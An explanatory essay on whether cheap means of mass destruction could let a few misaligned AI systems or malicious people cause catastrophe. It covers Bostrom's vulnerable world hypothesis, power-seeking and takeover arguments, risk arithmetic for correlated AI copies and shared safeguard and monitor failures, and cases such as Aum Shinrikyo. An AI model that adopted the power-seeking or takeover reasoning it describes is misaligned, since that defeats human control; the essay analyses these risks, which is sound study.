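# Could misaligned agents cause catastrophe with cheap means of mass destruction?

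## The argument in outline

The cheap-means argument is roughly that if a means of mass destruction becomes cheap and easy enough to use, a few malicious or careless agents among very many are enough to cause a catastrophe, even if almost all the others behave well. A catastrophe here is an event that kills millions of people or more. Human extinction is a separate outcome and much harder to cause. The agents may be people, people using artificial intelligence (AI), or AI systems acting on their own. Many writers had touched on the idea before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first detailed analysis of it in 2019. Its main illustration is a story about nuclear weapons.

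### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* starts from real events. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either takes a great deal of effort and money. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb. Physics does not allow this, but nobody knew that in 1933.

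Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. Few would have listened if he had withheld the reason. Meanwhile, physics would have advanced, and an insight that took someone of Szilard's ability in 1933 would soon have been within reach of any inventive science student.

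He might persuade Albert Einstein, and the two of them might persuade President Roosevelt, as they more or less did in reality. The government would then ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It could not explain the ban without revealing the danger, so the ban would be very hard to defend in politics and in court. Universities would close their physics departments, and the physicists who had lost their field would wonder what the danger was. Some would work it out and tell colleagues to show that they knew, and someone who thought the ban was wrong would publish it. Careless or disgruntled employees of the government laboratories would leak information. Even if the American ban worked perfectly, scientists in other countries would be free to make the same discovery.

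In Bostrom's scenario, the destruction of a few cities might create the political will to take the bomb's ingredients out of people's hands. Banning metal is not feasible, because civilisation could hardly exist without it. A state can ban glassmaking and seize window panes, but broken glass will remain scattered around for a long time, and people will have hidden batteries before the police arrive. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with grudges and people who just want to see what happens continue to destroy cities. In the optimistic ending, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together, though the knowledge of how to make one survives.

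The story doesn't assume a villainous organisation or an unusual amount of wickedness. Once the bomb is easy to make, ordinary variation among people is enough to cause catastrophe. The difficulty of making the fissile material protected the real world. By Bostrom's count only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), adds a calculation that makes this protection look rather accidental. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but the energy released by a kilotonne of explosive yield would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Nothing obvious in advance guaranteed that making a bomb would cost so much more than the energy it releases.

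### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

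That condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
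3. Motives are diverse. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom uses "anarchic" to describe conditions within countries as well as relations between states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. At present, each such failure kills a few people.

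Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. The first would now mean more than a billion deaths, which as a share of humanity is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The second has no precedent either, since world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, and people could accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent something less than extinction. But the threshold is still far above that for a catastrophe as defined earlier. An attack that killed ten million people would fall short of devastation by a factor of more than a hundred. So someone can reject the vulnerable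 world hypothesis and still accept that cheap means of destruction would lead to catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because the world might leave the default condition in time.

The relevant kind of black ball in the paper is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy it has to be. Other kinds depend on incentives that would sway ordinary people or governments, such as the advantage of a nuclear first strike, or on a hidden danger that nobody foresaw.

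In a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of signs that the world is heading towards a Type-1 vulnerability. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for one and found nothing strong. Sandberg reported that the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb score about the same on an index of theoretical lethality per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

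This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the trend is already plain. It is weaker against a sudden discovery, because the record of past weapons would have given no hint of fission. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that they lived in a vulnerable world until their chemistry was good enough to start a fire that would consume everything in its path. It is little comfort that such a disaster has never happened by chance, because chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, and someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the friendly world hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even with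 governance as it is now. He treats the vulnerable and friendly world hypotheses as ends of a range.

### Misalignment, instrumental convergence and power-seeking

Three terms come from the study of AI. A misaligned agent is an AI system that acts on aims or habits its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) distinguishes this from incompetence by comparing a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Even slight misalignment counts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, notes that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources,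 power and survival. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the thesis, and also lists better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals intact among these means. Power-seeking is acquiring resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what people have approved.

### The premises

With these terms in place, the cheap-means argument goes as follows.

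1. A means of mass destruction exists, or will exist, that costs little in money, skill and materials.
2. Very many agents are able to get it and use it.
3. A few of those agents would use it, out of malice, by mistake, or because someone told them to.
4. Nothing reliably stops them beforehand or contains the damage afterwards.
5. So a catastrophe is likely.

Premise 1 is about technology, and is mostly a matter for physicists, chemists and biologists. Nielsen at first thought it was purely a question about the laws of nature, but he changed his mind because it also depends on conditions in the world. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic, for instance, depends on whether people's immune systems can fight it off. A change in the world's defences can therefore make premise 1 false even if it used to be true.

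Premise 2 is about agents, but it also depends on technology and institutions. A technique may be simple and still need a machine that only licensed laboratories can buy. AI could matter a great deal here. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* describes one mechanism: large projects have always needed the labour of many people, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to work on, such as mass murder. If AI can supply the labour, someone with such a project no longer has to recruit people. AI Impacts also raises the objection that this mechanism may be real but have only a small effect.

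Premise 3 concerns only agents. It is broader than Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which mentions only the apocalyptic residual, because it also includes careless and obedient agents. The obedient case is odd in a discussion of misaligned agents, because an AI system that faithfully helps a murderer is doing what its user intended and so is not misaligned by the definition above. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that catastrophic misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and that it requires different safeguards than a system with bad aims of its own.

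Premise 4 is about institutions such as police, regulators, suppliers, health services and AI companies. Bostrom builds it into the hypothesis through the default condition, and he suggests making it false through surveillance on a scale no state has yet attempted. The threat of punishment is not enough, since members of the apocalyptic residual will act even if they are certain to get caught. AI Impacts points out that if AI adds to the world's supply of skilled thinking in general, it should speed up protective work as well as dangerous work.

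Whether the conclusion follows depends on the quantities behind "cheap", "very many", "a few" and "reliably". A person could accept every premise in a weak sense without having to accept that a catastrophe is likely.

### How this differs from the takeover argument

A different, better-known argument about dangerous AI relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. In Carlsmith's version, people will become able to build AI systems that plan ahead and understand how power works, and will have strong incentives to do so. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use will then seek power over humans, and humanity will eventually lose control permanently. Bostrom's example from 2012 is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate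 the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself, and humans are both a physical resource and a possible threat. On this argument, most capable misaligned agents are dangerous whatever their goals.

A misaligned system can be harmless by the standard of the takeover argument and still cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, cuts off one of them during certain storms. That could do real harm, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power, and Carlsmith concludes that its behaviour "poses no threat to the entire future". That seems right for a grid controller, which can do only limited damage to two towns. But if a system with an equally narrow fault had access to something that can kill millions of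 people at one stroke, it could do so without any interest in power. This does not refute Carlsmith, whose subject is the permanent loss of humanity's future.

The arguments also differ in how common the dangerous agents have to be. Carlsmith's premise is strictly that some systems will seek power, but the reason for expecting this is a general tendency among misaligned planners. Thorstad finds neither the informal case for that tendency nor the formal theorems about it strong enough, and objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. If this objection succeeds, there could still be exceptions, just as some people do rob banks. A takeover would be difficult if most agents were scrupulous, but the cheap-means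 argument requires only a rare exception that can do enough damage alone.

Some writers think the focus on takeover has misled people. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superhuman AI is the power it confers, whoever wields it. He is most concerned that it could uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill most of it. Nielsen thinks the many people who dismiss the whole subject because they find rogue AI implausible are making a mistake. He also thinks that making each AI system obedient would not help much, because other people can build or modify systems without the restraints. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also moves away from the usual power-seeking story. His more modest worry is that some fraction of AI systems' strange behaviours will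 be both persistent and destructive.

Nielsen calls takeover an instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which seems to stretch the category. An AI system could in principle take control through money, persuasion and patient work, without any cheap weapon, so a person could deny premise 1 and still fear a takeover. The desire to take over can even reduce the danger from cheap weapons of mass destruction, because an agent that wants to rule the world has some reason to keep them out of everyone's hands, while an agent without that desire may have no such reason. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom remarks that a single dominant power, if unsure of its own stability, might prefer not to develop technologies that make such weapons easy to produce, because of the havoc they could cause if it fell apart.

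## How a rare motive adds up across many agents

A rare exception matters only if there are enough agents for one to turn up. Let p be the chance that a given agent uses a means of mass destruction in a given year, and let N be the number of agents able to do so. The chance that one agent refrains is 1 − p. If the agents act independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one acts is

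1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of at least one act in a year is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). This depends only on Np, the expected number of acts per year. If p is one in a million, the annual risk is about 1 per cent with ten thousand agents and 63 per cent with a million. With ten million, the chance of a year without an act is less than one in 10,000.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

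In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) applied this arithmetic to how long civilisations capable of interstellar communication last. That lifetime is the most uncertain term in the Drake equation, which estimates how many such civilisations exist in the galaxy. In Sotos's model, E entities (people, groups or states) each control a means of ending civilisation, and each has a probability P of using it in any given year. He assumes that the entities act independently and that the first use is fatal. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is always less than 1/(EP) years.

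If 10,000 actors hold the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival falls to half in about 69 years. With a million actors, it falls to half in about eight months.

To estimate E, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.5 million names appeared on papers indexed under "genetic techniques", and almost 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. Sotos thought a few new discoveries could quickly raise E to 10,000. If P were then one in ten million, the median survival time would be nearly 700 years, but the risk would reach 1 per cent within ten years. With a million actors, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent. If the number of actors grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

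The model could also explain why the galaxy seems empty. Survival decays exponentially, so only one civilisation in 10^24 survives for 80 times the median survival time. With a million actors and a P of one in a billion, that is about 56,000 years.

The multiplication is sound, so only the inputs can be disputed, and the estimate of E is weak. Being able to publish in genetics is very different from being able to end civilisation, and Sotos grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The dangerous technique itself is hypothetical. The model also assumes that the means never fails once someone triggers it. This is less plausible for ending civilisation than for killing millions, though Sotos allows other endpoints. Another objection is that defences would catch up long before centuries had passed. Sotos replies that E already reflects the balance between attack and defence, and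 that a series of different threats, each lasting a year or so until someone finds the remedy, would together create a long period of danger.

If P varies between people, survival is even less likely than in Sotos's basic model, because one person who is certain to act will cause a catastrophe even if nobody else would. Sotos says this of variation in P generally, but uncertainty about the rate that everyone shares makes survival more likely. If EP is 0.01, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent. If EP is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, the average is the same but the chance of surviving is 57 per cent, because half of the possibilities carry no risk. Nobody knows the true rate even roughly, so using a best average guess in the formula will overstate the risk over long periods.

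### Motive, success and interception

The single number p hides at least three others. An agent must form the intention, the attempt must be good enough to work, and nobody must stop it:

p = motive × chance of success × (1 − chance of interception)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a million agents makes a serious attempt each year. A million agents would then make one attempt a year on average. If a tenth of attempts would succeed without any policing, the annual risk of at least one success is 9.5 per cent. To bring that down to about 1 per cent, the authorities would have to intercept 90 per cent of attempts. An annual risk of 1 per cent still adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. With a hundred million agents, the authorities would have to intercept 99.9 per cent of attempts to achieve the same annual risk.

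As long as the total risk is small, doubling any one of the factors has about the same effect as doubling any other. Using an AI system can increase a person's chance of completing a harmful task, an effect called uplift. Uplift that takes amateurs from a 1 per cent to a 10 per cent chance of success raises the risk about as much as having ten times as many amateurs.

But the factors may not be independent, so a high interception rate can be misleading. If ten of a hundred plots are competent and ninety are hopeless, police who catch only the hopeless ones have a 90 per cent interception rate but have not reduced the risk, because those plots would have failed anyway.

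### Ease against harm

The discussion so far has assumed that one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe, but Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability also covers weapons that must be used many times to devastate civilisation. He illustrates the range with three scenarios. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at home in an afternoon, and the world is clearly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability because most cities would probably escape, although well-funded terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from one release. Bostrom counts this as a Type-1 vulnerability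 and would expect civilisation to be destroyed within a few years.

The risk of catastrophe depends on how the expected number of successful uses compares with the number needed to cause it. Killing 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, takes about 1,200 uses if each kills a million people, but only two if each kills a billion. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Hundreds of them could cause that much damage by each destroying one city for private reasons, without knowing of each other or agreeing on anything.

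When devastation requires hundreds of successful uses of a weapon, the total number of uses is quite predictable. If independent agents produce 2,000 successful uses on average, a total below 1,800 is practically impossible. The risk of devastation therefore rises from almost zero to almost certainty over a narrow range of expected uses, whereas it climbs gradually for weapons that need only one release. In practice, the first few attacks would change the odds of later ones. Bostrom expects them to give everyone the idea, and governments would presumably respond too.

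Halving the number of would-be attackers greatly reduces the risk if the expected number of successes is well below what a disaster requires, but hardly reduces it if the expected number is far above. The formula covers the first case, where halving the motive factor halves a small risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. This doesn't conflict with the formula, because he is considering technologies already in the dangerous class without knowing how destructive they will be. Someone able to kill a million people might about as easily be able to kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers required therefore ranges over several powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers a tenth of that range if it spans a factor of a thousand, and a twentieth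 if it spans a factor of a million.

### Many copies, few models

All of this assumes that agents act independently, which is roughly true of people with private grudges but much less plausible for AI systems. A million instances (running copies) of the same AI model have the same parameters and so, to a large extent, the same dispositions. Different models can also share faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists shared architectures and training data among the causes, and adds that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.

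The table compares four cases. In each there are a million instances, and the average number of destructive acts is exactly one a year.

| Case | Chance of at least one act in a year | Typical number of acts if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent: each instance has a one-in-a-million chance | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| Partly shared, ten models: each has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes one instance in 10,000 act | 9.6% | about 10 |
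| Partly shared, one model: the same flaw, with the same 1% chance | 1% | about 100 |
| Fully shared: a one-in-a-million chance that every instance acts | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

The number of distinct models can matter more than the number of copies. In the case with one partly flawed model, running a hundred times as many copies would leave the risk at 1 per cent, because a flawed model with a million copies is already practically certain to act. Replacing that model with ten separately trained ones would raise the risk to almost 10 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, make distinct models harder to count, because a modified version may have flaws that the original lacked.

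For the same average number of acts, shared dispositions make a catastrophe less likely if the weapon can cause one in a single act, but more likely if it takes fifty. Independent agents that average one act a year will practically never reach fifty, while a single flawed model will do so 1 per cent of the time.

Sharing also provides little protection unless almost all of the risk is shared. Suppose 90 per cent of each instance's one-in-a-million risk comes from a fault common to all instances, and the other 10 per cent from accidents particular to that instance, such as a peculiar instruction or an unlucky random choice of words. Across all instances, those accidents alone produce an annual risk of 9.5 per cent.

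In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the same questions at least 30 times. They split the models' errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These results are some evidence that copies of a model err independently, at least on long tasks. But thirty runs can't reveal much about behaviour that occurs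 once in a million, and a model whose runs vary a lot may still have a tendency that makes every run a little more dangerous.

Studies have found, however, that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

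Kim and colleagues also, in effect, tested the "at least one" formula directly. They simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each using a language model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, the chance that all 20 firms would reject an applicant would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview.

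Some of those applicants were presumably just unsuitable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if they all get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so not every agreement should be attributed to shared training. The simple formula still doesn't hold, though, because a situation that is hard for every model is itself a common cause of failure.

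A single model can also be more likely to behave badly on some requests than on others. If the chance of bad behaviour is p1 for one request, p2 for the next and so on, the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…, and a few unusual requests can contribute most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users send billions a day. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with sample size, so developers can use a small test to anticipate failures that did not occur in it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts. The method assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and the models they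 tested were of the Claude 3 generation.

A common flaw is at least easier to find. If one instance in 10,000 misbehaves, testers who run 30,000 realistic trials have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For a one-in-a-million fault they would need three million trials. But flaws shared between safeguards can also undermine the interception factor. Two safeguards that each catch 90 per cent of attempts let 1 per cent through if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if they miss the same attempts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that methods for making AI safe may share failure modes. One example is using one AI model to supervise another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistake themselves.

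### The unilateralist's curse

Adding agents can increase the danger even if none of them is malicious or defective. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Estimates contain errors, so the more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will badly overestimate the step's value.

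In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. A more relevant case is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had all kept it secret, but the magazine's staff believed that official secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It is still debatable whether they were right, but decent people can make a weapon easier for everyone else to build in this way.

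Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and each agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50 per cent for four agents, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

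The agents can share their evidence and reasoning, but this may not settle the disagreement, and it doesn't help if sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

They can also correct for the curse by adjusting their own judgement. An agent's decision to act matters only if everyone else has declined, so each agent should estimate the step's value on the assumption that all the others thought it a bad idea. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if its own estimate of the value is above 1, instead of above 0. For a step whose true value is −1, this lowers the chance that anyone acts from about 50 to 9 per cent.

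The agents can also keep their opinions and let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, but the authors prefer laws, established institutions or a majority vote. If the five agents in the example above vote, the chance of a wrong decision drops from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. Agents who can't communicate can try to imagine how the vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and they kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

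The LessWrong post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people often describe the unilateralist's curse as if it applied to any group of altruists, when it applies only to those who naively follow their own impressions. Its example is a group of scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Always staying silent can't be the whole answer, because if everyone did that, the others' silence would carry no information. In equilibrium, a scientist who favours publishing does so only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, that probability is about 15 per cent. The chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is then about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they are naive. A majority vote would still do much better, getting it wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so the argument for consulting other people still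 holds.

Another critic argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the historical record supports acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would probably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from more boldness. The historical record is also a poor guide to actions that could kill millions, because the gains from earlier successes would not make up for one such mistake.

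None of the remedies restrains someone who wants to cause harm. They could work for careful people, and perhaps for AI systems trained to consult before acting. But a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If five instances of one model make identical errors, the chance of a wrong decision is 16 per cent whether one decides alone or all five vote.

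## People who want mass death, and people who make mistakes

Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a count to check it against. The evidence consists of a handful of cases and a few attempts to classify the people who might want mass death.

### Who would press the button

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines a world where every citizen can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To cause human extinction on purpose, someone would have to want everybody else dead and also be willing to die. That rules out most of the people who come to mind. States want to survive. Political terrorists want to change the world, so they need it to survive, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to outlive them. Torres found no notable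 group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill anyone else.

Individuals are more worrying. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button, and that people with private grievances may be the most numerous type. This is speculation about what particular killers would have done with a weapon they never had, and it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

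The cheap-means argument also only needs people who are willing to cause a catastrophe, which is far less than extinction. In a later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres sorts dangerous people by four possible aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Only the last requires the killer's own death. A catastrophe doesn't even require killing "a large part" of humanity. So more people must be willing to cause a catastrophe than to cause extinction, but nobody knows how many more.

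Lists of people who have called for the end of humanity don't help much. The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out that one such list leaves out people who think it would be right to kill everyone but don't say so. Presumably such lists also include many people who would never act on what they said.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some had scientific expertise. According to Nielsen, the cult predicted that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would begin in 1997 and kill most of humanity, with its members among the saved. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse themselves, without most members knowing.

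The cult's biological weapons programme was the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have had, according to Philipp Bleek's *CNS Issue Brief*, but it achieved almost nothing. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how the cult released a toxin at several sites in 1990, including near the Japanese parliament, but it was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell. Seiichi Endo, who led this work and had trained in virology at Kyoto University, also tried and failed to produce Ebola.

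The chemical programme was more effective. On 20 March 1995, cult members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, though other writers put the deaths at 12 or 14. Nielsen quotes a historian who said that police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Figures like that assume that every dose reaches a victim, but the cult's attack killed only about a dozen people on one of the busiest railways in the world.

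The main study of why the weapons fell short is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. It is based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said at the launch of the first edition that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). So the biological programme had recruits, time and a virologist, but lacked the skill that comes from practice. Experiments with novices could test whether AI can supply that skill.

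Sceptics can cite this case because a large organisation with scientists on its staff tried for years to kill on a huge scale and failed. But it also shows that educated people in a rich and peaceful country can come to want mass death, and that a group can act on that wish repeatedly before anyone stops it. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician working alone, sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. He wanted to bring down industrial society, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that did so. Killing people was not his aim, but an end to industrial farming would starve a large part of humanity. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, also seems to have acted alone when he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before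 he could stand trial.

These cases allow a very crude estimate of how often skilled people try. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread weapons of this kind, Aum's and the 2001 letters. If the pool of skilled people is Sotos's 180,000 regular authors on genetic techniques, and two of them made a serious attempt in 35 years, the rate is about one in three million per person per year. With his broader pool of 1.5 million authors, it is about one in 26 million. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The pool was smaller in the 1990s, some failed attempts may never have come to light, and whoever sent the letters may not have wanted to kill more than a few people. Still, at one in three million, a million people with the necessary skill would make a serious attempt about once every three years.

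*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum's 1995 attack, none had happened. That is good evidence against the view that an attack was nearly certain within a decade, but it doesn't rule out a smaller risk. If the chance were 3 per cent a year, there would be a nearly even chance of 25 years without an attack. Such attacks have also been hard to carry out, so their absence doesn't show how many people would attempt them if they became easy.

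### Skill and motive

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals and small groups cause great harm, by accident or on purpose, without large facilities or rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, and Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Amodei builds on this warning, arguing that the ability to cause mass death and the motive to do it may be negatively correlated, and that this has protected everyone else. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. People like that rarely want to kill large numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but can't. An AI system that could guide the loner through each step, over weeks or months, would remove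 that protection.

The argument doesn't depend much on the correlation between skill and motive. Suppose, for illustration, that out of a billion adults, a thousand would release a plague if they could, and one in a thousand has the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, about one person would have both. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the expected number would be about 0.1. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to a thousand in either case. That is a thousandfold increase without the correlation and about a ten-thousandfold increase with it, so most of the increase comes from skill being rare.

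That is fortunate for Amodei, because the correlation is not well established. Many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that people who succeed at a difficult attack will be capable almost by definition, even if most people with the motive are not. This is a good answer for someone like Ivins. It is less convincing for terrorists in general, since shooting into a crowd takes little skill, and difficulty can't explain why some of the people who do it are educated. Aum also easily recruited people with good prospects. The correlation may hold for disturbed loners but not for people who join a movement.

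He predicts that once ability no longer matters, a substantial number of less able people who want to kill will start carrying out such attacks, as they already do with crimes like school shootings. His prediction assumes they would want this particular weapon.

### Would they go through with it?

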